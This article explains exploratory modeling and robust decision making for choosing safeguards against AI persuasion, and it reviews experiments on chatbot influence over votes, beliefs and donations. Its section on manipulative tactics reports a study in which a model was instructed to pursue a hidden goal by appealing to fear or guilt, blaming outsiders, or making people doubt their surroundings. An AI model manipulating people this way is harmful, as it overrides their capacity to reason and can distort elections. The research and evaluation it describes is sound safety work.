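# Exploratory modeling and robust decision making for AI influence risk

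## Deep uncertainty and the case for exploring many futures

Exploratory modeling uses computer simulations to compare policies when nobody can trust a forecast. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times, each time under different assumptions, and look for policies that give acceptable results in most of the runs. Robust decision making (RDM) is a procedure for choosing a policy based on such runs. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, did most of the work of developing it. Planners have used both methods mainly for water supply, climate and energy. Applying them to AI systems that influence what people believe is still largely a proposal.

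A company about to release a conversational AI model, or a regulator writing rules for such models, has to choose which safeguards against harmful persuasion to require. The company could train the model to refuse covert persuasion, scan conversations for manipulative tactics, restrict new accounts, or delay release until tests on volunteers come out well. Each option has drawbacks. A filter strict enough to stop a chatbot from scaring people away from a vaccine will probably also block some honest arguments for the vaccine. How large a drawback is worth accepting depends on how many people will be exposed to the model's persuasion, how much it will influence them, and how that influence will spread to people who never used the model. Experiments with volunteers give some evidence of how much the model influences people, but before release a developer can do little more than guess at exposure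 and spread.

### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

An insurer does not know which houses will burn down next year but has a good idea of how many will. This is ordinary risk, in which the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use "deep uncertainty" for a worse position, in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links the driving forces, the probabilities of its inputs, and the value of the possible outcomes.

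Persuasion safeguards face all of these. One analyst may think that a planted belief spreads like an infection, while another thinks that friends and family mostly pull a person back to where they started. These are different models, and changing the numbers in one may never turn it into the other. There is no long record of comparable releases from which to estimate the odds of wide exposure. And a health ministry and a civil liberties group could agree on every number and still disagree about how many honest conversations it is acceptable to block to prevent one case of manipulation.

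The forum article *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction for policy researchers, describes five levels of uncertainty. Level 1 is near-certainty. At level 2 the analyst knows the probabilities, and at level 3 only which futures are more likely than others. At level 4 the analyst can list the plausible futures but cannot rank them, and level 5 covers futures that nobody has thought of. Deep uncertainty means levels 4 and 5. In the persuasion decision, the size of the effect on one person seems to be around level 3, and its spread through a population closer to level 4.

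The level matters because of how standard decision analysis works. It gives each policy *i* a value *u<sub>ij</sub>* in each future *j*, gives each future a probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, and picks the policy with the largest expected value:

$$\max_i \sum_j p_j\,u_{ij}$$

Without the *p<sub>j</sub>* there is no sum to compute, and the article concludes that expected-utility reasoning becomes useless. The case for RDM doesn't require a claim that strong. Many statisticians would supply the probabilities from judgment, and whether one should ever decline to do so is disputed. For RDM, it is enough that the parties would supply very different probabilities.

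### Predict, then act, or the other way round

In the standard approach, which practitioners call "predict, then act," people first agree on how likely each future is and then work out the best policy. The eight-world example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the problem with this approach. Suppose a model tries to manipulate either 1 million or 10 million people and changes the minds of either 1% or 4% of them. Each person whose mind it changes then persuades either nobody or one more person. These three factors, with two values each, make eight worlds. With no safeguard, the number of changed minds ranges from 10,000 in the mildest world to 800,000 in the worst.

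An analyst who expects the mildest world and an analyst who expects the worst will want different safeguards. If they must agree on a forecast before discussing safeguards, they have to settle an argument that no available evidence can settle. An opponent of regulation can also defeat a proposed safeguard by attacking the forecast behind it, even if the safeguard would do well under the opponent's own forecast.

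RDM reverses the order. The analysts start with the safeguards already under consideration, run each one in all eight worlds and look at where it fails. They may find that they would both accept the same safeguard, for different reasons, or that they disagree about only two of the worlds. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), a short RAND summary of the method, draws the same contrast between RDM and using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future.

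### Models that nobody can validate

The reversal requires a different attitude to the model, and RAND came to it through a quarrel. In the early 1980s RAND was putting much effort into detailed combat simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces would take part, and the modelers had about two months while the ships were at sea. They declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use there was in insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

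In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), RAND computer scientist Steven Bankes separated predictive models, which experiments can validate, from exploratory models, which they cannot. A validated model can stand in for the real system. A run of an exploratory model is "a computational experiment that yields information about the model itself". It shows what follows from a set of assumptions. The consequences can be surprising even when each assumption looks harmless.

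Bankes thought most of the trouble with policy models came from mistaking one kind for the other. He illustrated this with a fable in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission a combat simulation that includes everything anyone thinks might matter. It grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs, so setting up a case takes longer than running it, and analysts can run only a few. Nobody can explain its results. The simulation eventually becomes too unwieldy to use, and work begins at once on a successor. Bankes proposed building several small models instead, each for one question, and adding detail only where rough runs had shown it would affect the choice. The following year, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) brought the distinction to a wider audience in the journal *Operations Research*.

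Bankes held that a model nobody can validate can still support a decision if its runs serve as steps in an argument, and he listed several forms of such argument. One is to reason from the least favourable case. Suppose, in the eight-world example, that a safeguard halves the number of changed minds everywhere and costs the same everywhere. In the mildest world it spares 5,000 people. If that justifies the cost, the safeguard is worth having in the other seven worlds too, and nobody needs to know which world is the real one. If not, the argument fails, and the analysts have to find out in which worlds the safeguard is worth its cost. Either way they learn something without a forecast, but what they learn depends on the assumption that the safeguard halves manipulation everywhere, which no number of runs can confirm. Bankes insisted that a result's relevance to the real problem has to be established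 from outside the model.

### Where the idea of robustness came from

Robustness was already a goal in 1968, when the operational researchers Shiv Gupta and Jonathan Rosenhead studied companies that build new factories one after another over several years. In *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, they pointed out that the plan that looks best today may turn out to be poor before it is finished. They advised choosing early, irreversible steps that keep as many good plans open as possible. Rosenhead and his colleagues later defined robustness as the flexibility that a first decision leaves to reach a result close to the best. AI developers face a close parallel when they choose between publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back, and offering the model through their own servers, where they can add safeguards later.

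In RDM, Lempert and colleagues use "robust" more broadly, for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and according to the parties' different value systems. They wrote their book to show that this approach could work for a problem as unwieldy as sustainable development over a century. They recommended ensembles of hundreds to millions of cases and had RAND experts play the opposing camps. No fixed near-term strategy proved robust in their demonstration. Strategies that set milestones did better, and one that also had a "safety valve" for cases in which a milestone turned out to cost too much did better still. Such policies, designed to change with new information, return to Rosenhead's concern for keeping options open.

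The 2019 book *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers RDM alongside related methods that focus on adaptive planning.

### The RDM cycle

An early application to climate policy shows the steps. Around 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-carbon technology. People tend to decide the answer in advance, based on their views about the role of government.

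1. Frame the decision. The parties list their goals, the options, the uncertainties and a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared four strategies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither.
2. Run the cases. The analysts test every strategy in every future. The climate model had thirty uncertain inputs, from the future cost of solar power to the way news of a technology travels between firms. The researchers required it to reproduce fifty years of economic history, then searched for sets of inputs that differed from one another as much as possible, and ended up with 1,611 futures.
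3. Find the failures. Statistical software searches the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it misses them.
4. Weigh the trade-offs. The parties compare strategies under those conditions. Probabilities can return at this point in a more useful form, because the parties can ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before they preferred another strategy.
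5. Revise. The parties repair the weak strategies, often by adding something to monitor and a response to prepare, and go round again.

In the climate study, the combination of tax and subsidy was the robust choice. Like any RDM result, this one depends on the model and the ranges used.

The cycle deliberately divides the work between people and computers. Lempert and colleagues note that people are good at spotting patterns and inventing options, but also readily ignore inconvenient facts. A computer can search the ensemble for counterexamples to a favourite plan, but it does not choose the policy. Step 5 can also lead back to step 1, since a failure sometimes reveals that the parties left out an option or measured the wrong thing.

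### Persuasion and manipulation

Measuring the wrong thing is a serious danger when modeling influence. For example, a model that counts every changed mind as harm will make a good public health campaign look like an attack.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. It uses "persuasion" broadly, for any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It includes deception, which deliberately plants a false belief, but not coercion, which removes options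 by force, or nudging, which changes how options are presented.

On this account, manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it overrides a person's right to make up their own mind. It does harm through its outcome only if it works and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold in their experiments because ethics rules would not let them inflict real harm on volunteers. They also point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

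They call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to a manipulative tactic, a fair argument or both. A simulation that treats these figures as "people manipulated" will overstate the harm by an unknown amount.

When harm is the sum of many small effects, blocking any one of them prevents little of it. Someone who wants an AI model's help to build a biological weapon needs particular pieces of information, and withholding one crucial piece may stop the whole attempt, but manipulation spread thinly over a population has no such piece to withhold. In the illustrative world where the model reaches 10 million people, changes the minds of 1% of them and the effect spreads no further, it changes 100,000 minds. If each person has one conversation, 9.9 million conversations have no effect, and blocking one of the other 100,000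 spares one person. Many of those 100,000 may look like slightly one-sided answers to ordinary questions.

However, if a single operator runs a campaign through accounts that the developer can identify, closing the accounts may end it, and a developer can always decline to release the model. Otherwise, safeguards can only make the model's attempts at influence less frequent or weaker, or limit how far the effects spread. Nobody can tell whether a 30% cut is enough by inspecting conversations one at a time, because that depends on their total effect. A simulation can at least show which factors matter to the answer.

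### The XLRM frame for persuasion safeguards

RDM analysts usually sort the material for step 1 under four letters, XLRM. Lempert and colleagues used the letters partly to keep track of what the different parties had put forward. The table applies them to persuasion safeguards, with the illustrative example on the right.

| Letter | Meaning | For persuasion safeguards | Eight-world example (illustrative) |
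|---|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the decision maker's control | People exposed, effect on each person, spread to others, bad actors' moves to other models | 1 or 10 million people; 1% or 4% moved; no spread or one more person each |
| L | Policy levers | Refusal training, monitoring of conversations, account limits, staged release | Any safeguard that lowers one or more of the three factors |
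| R | Relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to results | Rules that turn exposure into changed beliefs and pass them on | Multiplication of the three factors |
| M | Measures of success | People manipulated, honest persuasion lost, cost of the safeguard | Number of changed minds |

What counts as a lever in the table depends on who is deciding. A developer has to list its competitors' safeguards under X, whereas a regulator may be able to set them and can list them under L. The forum article *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) similarly requires a lever to be within the reach of whoever receives the advice and concrete enough to act on, which would rule out "more transparency".

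The R row can contain as much hidden uncertainty as the X row. In the 2003 book, a future consists of a choice of X and a choice of R, so analysts who disagree about whether beliefs spread or fade can build and run both versions. The eight-world example has only one R, multiplication, which leaves out the possibility that people grow wary after the first few attempts. A serious study would have to include that possibility.

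*Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* recommends keeping the measures (M) separate rather than combining them into one score, because parties with opposed values will not agree on the weights. That seems right for persuasion safeguards. The ministry can then check how many people were manipulated, the civil liberties group can check how much honest persuasion was lost in the same runs, and both can see how much more of one harm they would have to accept to reduce the other.

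### How far the methods have reached AI

Two of the forum articles already mentioned make up a series for AI governance researchers, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, which has nearly the same title as the 2019 book. The first grew out of a 2022 conference talk in Berlin and explains the methods. The second, *Rebooting AI Governance*, came out in August 2023 and applies them to AI. It proposes simulating governments, companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents that follow their own rules, then finding the futures in which things go badly. An optimization program would search for policies that do well in those futures, and researchers would retest these policies in tens of thousands of others. The article sketches two cases, fairness between demographic groups and existential risk from AI, and warns that the sketches are very rough. Neither case concerns persuasion,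 and the article describes no finished model. It is best read as a coarse research proposal, which is how its author describes it.

MTAIR is a project to map the competing hypotheses about AI risk and turn the map into a quantitative model. The model would combine expert judgments to estimate, for example, the probability that a given approach prevents a catastrophe. An RDM study would instead look for the conditions under which the same approach fails. The two may differ less than this suggests, since MTAIR's planners also meant users to be able to replace the experts' estimates with their own.

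A 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership, returned to the subject. Its author had seen many probabilistic forecasts about AI, and scenario models that mostly dealt with broad strategy, but no computational exploratory modeling. The proposal suggests an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy to adapt it for them. The author warns that if several think tanks test their plans on the same base model, they may all miss the same failure. The author also says that someone still needs to check whether think tanks have the time or desire to use such a model.

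One author's experience is weak evidence about a whole field, and a company could have done such an analysis without publishing it. A search that included work published since the proposal found no completed exploratory-modeling or RDM study of safeguards against AI persuasion.

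## What goes into the model: evidence on AI persuasion and its gaps

A model of AI influence on a vote needs estimates of how many people have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, how much the conversation changes their choices, and how much of that change lasts. It also needs to account for how much people spread their new opinions to friends and how much messages from the other side undo the change. Safeguards can block helpful conversations as easily as harmful ones, so the model needs an estimate of that loss too. Experimenters have measured the effect of a single conversation many times and its persistence several times, but their experiments provide little evidence on the other inputs.

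### The effect of one conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

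Much of the variation came from things a developer can change quickly. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but different in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than a point, while telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. So an effect measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. The developers of the largest models also can't cap the effect, because a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive replies.

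A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. They again measured agreement with a UK policy, this time relative to a chat about something non-political. The AI models moved people by 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (including four world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect only to 9.7 points.

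The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting the length and speed of replies might therefore work as a safeguard that doesn't require anyone to judge what the model wrote, but it would also hinder long, honest explanations.

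Other studies found a smaller advantage for AI conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with campaign material on American policy questions. A chatbot persuaded people about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, and in a second experiment it did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, whereas the 2025 UK experiments found a conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The amount of text may explain part of the disagreement, since Chen's chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, about as much as the 2026 models wrote in one reply.

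Whether people know they are talking to a machine may matter little. Chen and colleagues had the chatbot present itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and found no difference in its persuasive effect. If that holds elsewhere, requiring chatbots to identify themselves would do little to reduce the persuasive effect entered into the model, whatever the rule's other merits.

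### Points on a scale and changed decisions

None of the figures so far measures the share of people who change a decision. If 100 voters all rate a policy at 30 out of 100 and a chatbot moves each of them to 40, the average rises by 10 points, but all of them still oppose the policy. If the chatbot instead moves 20 of them to 80 and leaves the rest at 30, the average also rises by 10 points, but 20 people now support the policy. To model an election, researchers need to know which of these happened, and whether people who come to support a policy will vote any differently.

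The 2026 experiments do give one result as a share of people. Of those who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. This figure is still unsuitable as a model input because it leaves out everyone who was not initially opposed, may count people who moved only slightly across the midpoint, and concerns a policy rather than a vote.

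Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by asking people how they would vote. In experiments on the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants and that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

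Stated votes moved less than that in the United States. After the conversation, the share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada, it rose by 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the rise for Poilievre was only 2.5 points.

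Lin and colleagues also compared people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates, and found larger differences of 2.2 to 3.1 points in the United States, 8.4 to 9.8 in Canada and 6.3 to 9.5 in Poland. These differences combine a push toward one candidate with a push toward the other. The before-and-after change is the better guide for a single campaign whose opponent isn't using the same tool.

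Both are still stated intentions. In the American experiment, the chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted more likely to say they would vote, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. A model that counts only changes in candidate choice misses this effect.

There is less evidence on behaviour than on attitudes. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The money was real, but the sums were small, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. A modeler who converts attitude points into votes at a fixed rate is making an assumption that these experiments did not test.

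### Manipulative tactics and their success

Before releasing a model, a developer can use software to count its manipulative messages. In a Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether this count is a good substitute for measuring changed decisions. They ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. For one group, they told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it the hidden goal but no such tactics, and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

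The instructions changed the model's messages much more than its results. In the public policy experiments, the researchers counted tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when they had asked for them and 8.8% when they had not. Both versions of the model did better than the cards on most measures, and neither did detectably better than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while blaming an outside group and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more.

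In a simulation, the number of manipulative tactics in a conversation is therefore not a valid proxy for the conversation's effect. A filter that removed every such tactic would reduce the wrong done to people's capacity to reason, but it might leave the number of changed votes almost the same. An analyst who assumed that halving the tactics halves the effect would overestimate how much the filter reduces vote changes.

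The setting also mattered a good deal. The model was most effective in finance, where participants divided a hypothetical sum between two invented funds, and least effective in health, where they chose between invented food supplements. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief. The health cards presented reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, so the weak result may be due as much to the comparison as to the model. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure. Modelers therefore should not use a range from British policy debates unaltered in a model of Indian health decisions.

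The DeepMind figures are also awkward to convert into an input. The study reports them as odds relative to people who read the cards, and the cards were themselves persuasive. A simulation needs the difference between what people did with the AI and what they would have done without it.

### Reach

Chen and colleagues use an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Nearly all the experiments measure acceptance among people who received the message because researchers paid them to take part. Outside experiments, a campaign has to get strangers to open a chat window and stay there.

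Experiments with paid participants don't show how many people would reply without payment, or who they would be. People who choose to argue politics with a chatbot may be more open to persuasion than paid volunteers, or may already agree with it. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges. In the 2025 UK experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges with their full fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that people find these conversations absorbing once they start. But they had already signed up for a survey and set the time aside. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real politics.

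Surveys about imagined contact can measure how people feel about such contact, but they do not provide the missing reply rate. For example, for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), researchers in the US and the UK asked people to imagine that a campaign chatbot had contacted them to change their minds.

Cost estimates provide some indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues combined their survey results with the real-world costs of getting people's attention, and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Their experiments measured support for policies, so someone counted as persuaded may not have changed their vote. They also judged that conventional campaigns were much easier to scale up, and concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies. A low cost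 per voter in a small chatbot campaign would not show that a much larger one was possible.

General-purpose chatbots are another route to voters, and one that needs no advertising. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, sometimes to talk about politics, and a popular model that leaned one way in its ordinary answers would reach many of these people. Total use greatly overstates that reach, though, because most conversations have nothing to do with a vote. The effect per conversation would probably be lower as well, since a slanted sentence in reply to a question about tax is much briefer than the 14 minutes of argument in the typical 2026 conversation.

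Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, and can therefore matter more. If so, exposure may have the largest influence on the model's result, even though it is the input with the weakest evidence.

### Persistence

Several teams questioned their participants again later. How much of the original effect remained depended on the delay and on what the teams asked about.

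| Study | Outcome | Delay | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Stated vote, US | More than a month | 50–63% |
| Lin and colleagues | Candidate preference, US | More than a month | 34% |
| Chen and colleagues | Views on immigration policy, US | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Views on policy, UK | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Views on policy, UK | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

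The figures for stated votes are the most relevant, but they are less firm than they look. Lin and colleagues calculated them from how far each person's immediate change predicted their later change. If everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view, the 50–63% would fall to 37–43%. In a direct comparison of the two groups at follow-up, the effect on voting for Harris was still 3.0 points, almost all of the original effect, but the effect on voting for Trump had vanished. Both estimates have wide margins of error.

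In the longest and most recent follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from their policy experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the original conversation.

These results do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the observed figure was 14%. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss comes early and a small remainder lasts. A modeler therefore cannot extend one monthly figure to any election date. The right value depends on how long before the vote people have the conversation, which a campaign can choose. It may also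 depend on repetition, as Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### Passing on and counter-messages

All of these experiments paired one participant with one persuader. They did not measure whether participants later convinced anyone else, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly addresses manipulation at the level of groups or society. Conversations afterwards could multiply the effect by more than 1 if participants persuade others, or by less than 1 if friends and family talk them out of their new opinions.

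The persistence measured in these studies already reflects some counter-messages, because participants encountered newspapers, relatives and campaign advertisements during the month or ten months before they answered again. An analyst who uses these measurements and then subtracts more for everyday counter-argument will count it twice. The studies do not cover an organised reply aimed at the same people. In Lin's experiments, each participant heard from only one chatbot.

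Suppose two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots and reach equally many voters. Their effects could nearly cancel out, leaving the election result unchanged even though many people on both sides had been manipulated. A model that records only the net change would show almost no harm. That would be the right answer only if the parties to the decision care about the outcome of the vote and not about what happened to the voters.

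### Useful persuasion that a safeguard would block

A strict filter could catch honest persuasion, such as health campaigns. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a review of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on behavior. The donations to Save the Children are another benefit of persuasion.

To estimate the loss, an analyst would need to know how many useful conversations there are, what share of them the safeguard would block, how much good each one does and how long the benefit lasts. These studies show only that some of the conversations do good. None of them measured how much helpful persuasion a safeguard blocked.

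It is hard to tell useful persuasion from harmful persuasion, even after it has happened. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive set-ups produced the highest share of inaccurate claims, 29.7% compared with 16.0% on average. In 2026, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it wrote was false. A filter for false claims would therefore leave much of the persuasion in place, some of it useful and some of it manipulative.

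### The eight-world example

In its full form, the illustrative example concerns a single vote, and persistence replaces the spread to others, because experiments at least give some idea of persistence. The harm *S* is the share of the electorate whose choice the AI has changed when the vote takes place:

$$S = r \times e \times p$$

- Reach *r* is the share of the electorate that has a persuasive conversation with the AI: 2% or 20%.
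- Effect *e* is the net share of those people who change their choice: 2% or 10%.
- Persistence *p* is the part of that change that lasts until the vote: 0.25 or 0.75.

Each world has a three-letter name that gives its reach, effect and persistence, in that order, with H for high and L for low. HLH has high reach, low effect and high persistence, so its harm is 20% × 2% × 0.75, or 0.30% of the electorate. A world counts as a failure if *S* is above 0.25%. The table shows the harm in each world with no safeguard.

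| World | Reach *r* | Effect *e* | Persistence *p* | Harm *S* | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 2% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.01% | No |
| LLH | 2% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.03% | No |
| LHL | 2% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.05% | No |
| LHH | 2% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.15% | No |
| HLL | 20% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.10% | No |
| HLH | 20% | 2% | 0.75 | 0.30% | Yes |
| HHL | 20% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.50% | Yes |
| HHH | 20% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.50% | Yes |

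The ranges and the threshold are invented. In an electorate of 50 million, the threshold would be 125,000 people. At the price Chen and colleagues estimated, persuading that many would cost $6 million to $9.3 million, if the price held at that scale and every persuaded voter changed their vote and stuck with the change.

The evidence supports some of the ranges better than others. The low value for *e* is close to the American shift toward Harris. The high value is above every effect Lin and colleagues measured for a single chatbot, and slightly above their largest difference between opposing chatbots. Since their participants had agreed to talk, the true figure for the public could be under 2%. For *p*, the measurements at about a month fall between the two values, but the 14% left after five to ten months is below the low value. The high value of 0.75 would suit conversations in the last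 days of a campaign, which none of the follow-ups covered. These studies provide no evidence for either value of *r*.

The formula also simplifies by counting every changed choice as harm, even one that came from fair argument, and by leaving out any loss of useful persuasion. It treats reach and effect as independent, although a campaign that reached ten times as many people would probably reach less attentive ones. Three failures in eight worlds do not imply a 37.5% chance of failure, because the worlds have no assigned probabilities.

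Some of the verdicts are more sensitive to errors in the inputs than others. HLH barely fails, and it would pass if any one of its three factors were a sixth lower. An organised reply from the other side could also make it pass. Among the worlds that pass, LHH is closest to the threshold. It would fail if every three people who changed their choice led more than two others to do the same. HHH would still fail if its harm were a fifth as large.

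## Running many simulated futures

The eight worlds of the illustrative example form a full grid, which includes every combination of factor values. A serious model of AI influence would have more factors, such as how often people return to the chatbot and how soon the other side replies, and more values for each. Ten factors with five values each would produce 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 futures. At one second per run, testing a single safeguard in all of them would take 113 days.

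*Experimental Design*, a guide from the Joint Global Change Research Institute (JGCRI) in the United States, gives two ways to reduce the number of combinations to run. Analysts can drop combinations that are implausible or redundant, or run only a sample of them.

### Sampling the futures

In random sampling, often called Monte Carlo sampling, the computer draws a value for every factor independently in each run. The method is simple, and analysts can add more runs at any time, but a small random sample usually has clumps and gaps. If an analyst draws four values of reach at random, the chance that one lands in each quarter of its range is about 9%.

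Latin hypercube sampling prevents this. The computer divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are runs, uses every slice exactly once, and shuffles the order separately for each factor. The table shows four such runs of the illustrative model, using the middle of each slice. (Software usually picks a random point within the slice.)

| Run (illustrative) | Reach | Effect | Persistence | Harm | Above 0.25%? |
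|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25% | 7% | 0.44 | 0.13% | No |
| 2 | 8.75% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.18% | No |
| 3 | 13.25% | 9% | 0.31 | 0.37% | Yes |
| 4 | 17.75% | 5% | 0.56 | 0.50% | Yes |

Four runs can cover the full range of each factor, whether there are three factors or ten, but they don't cover every combination. No run in this sample has high values for all three factors, so the largest harm in the sample is 0.50%, while the worst corner of the grid reaches 1.50%. More runs narrow this gap, and analysts can manually add any corner that concerns them.

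### Chance inside the model

Unlike the illustrative formula, a simulation in which people meet at random can give a different answer each time, so analysts run each future several times with different random numbers. Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, averaged 20 runs for each combination of settings. One of their charts combines 20 levels of one factor with 20 levels of another, making 400 combinations and 8,000 runs.

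An average over 20 runs can hide rare outcomes. Axelrod and his co-authors found that settings that normally kept polarization low occasionally produced runs that ended four times as polarized. If an outcome occurs in 1% of runs, a set of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it. Twenty runs may therefore be far too few to test a safeguard meant to prevent rare disasters.

Analysts also need to test every policy in the same futures. For example, a safeguard that halves reach would cut the harm in run 3 of the table from 0.37% to 0.19%. An analyst who tested run 3 only with the safeguard and run 1 only without it would compare 0.19% with 0.13% and wrongly conclude that the safeguard had made things worse.

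In models that involve chance, analysts can also give each policy the same random numbers, so that the simulated people start out the same and meet in the same order. The worked example in Python Health Data Science's *Experimentation* does this, with 150 repeats of each experiment. Sharing random numbers removes much of the noise from a comparison, but it can also make a chance result look like a general pattern. When Axelrod's team moved the whole simulated population to the right by various medium amounts, every run ended with about 20 people at the far left and 80 at the far right. A footnote explains that the split was identical because all the runs had the same starting positions and random seed.

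### What the software automates

The EMA Workbench, an open-source Python package from Delft University of Technology, automates most of this bookkeeping. The analyst connects a model and lists the uncertain factors with their ranges, the policy levers, and the outcomes to record. The package then samples the futures, using Latin hypercube sampling by default, and runs every policy in every future. In the example in its *General Introduction*, 100 futures and 10 policies make 1,000 experiments. The package also connects to models built in Excel or in simulation programs such as NetLogo and Vensim, and can spread the runs over a computer cluster.

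Language models can now help write the simulation models. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 Instant to turn plain-language descriptions of two planning problems, one about lake pollution and one about selling wind power, into Python models for the Workbench. They got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. Both problems were hypothetical, and the first is a standard exercise with public code. People still have to decide which ranges are plausible and which theories of influence to include.

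### Treating the model's form as an input

Analysts often vary the numbers in a model without changing its structure. *Modelling Uncertainty* (2018), a Delft dissertation, criticises this habit. It argues that most studies of decisions under deep uncertainty reuse models built to give a single best account, so the analysis leaves out disagreement about structure.

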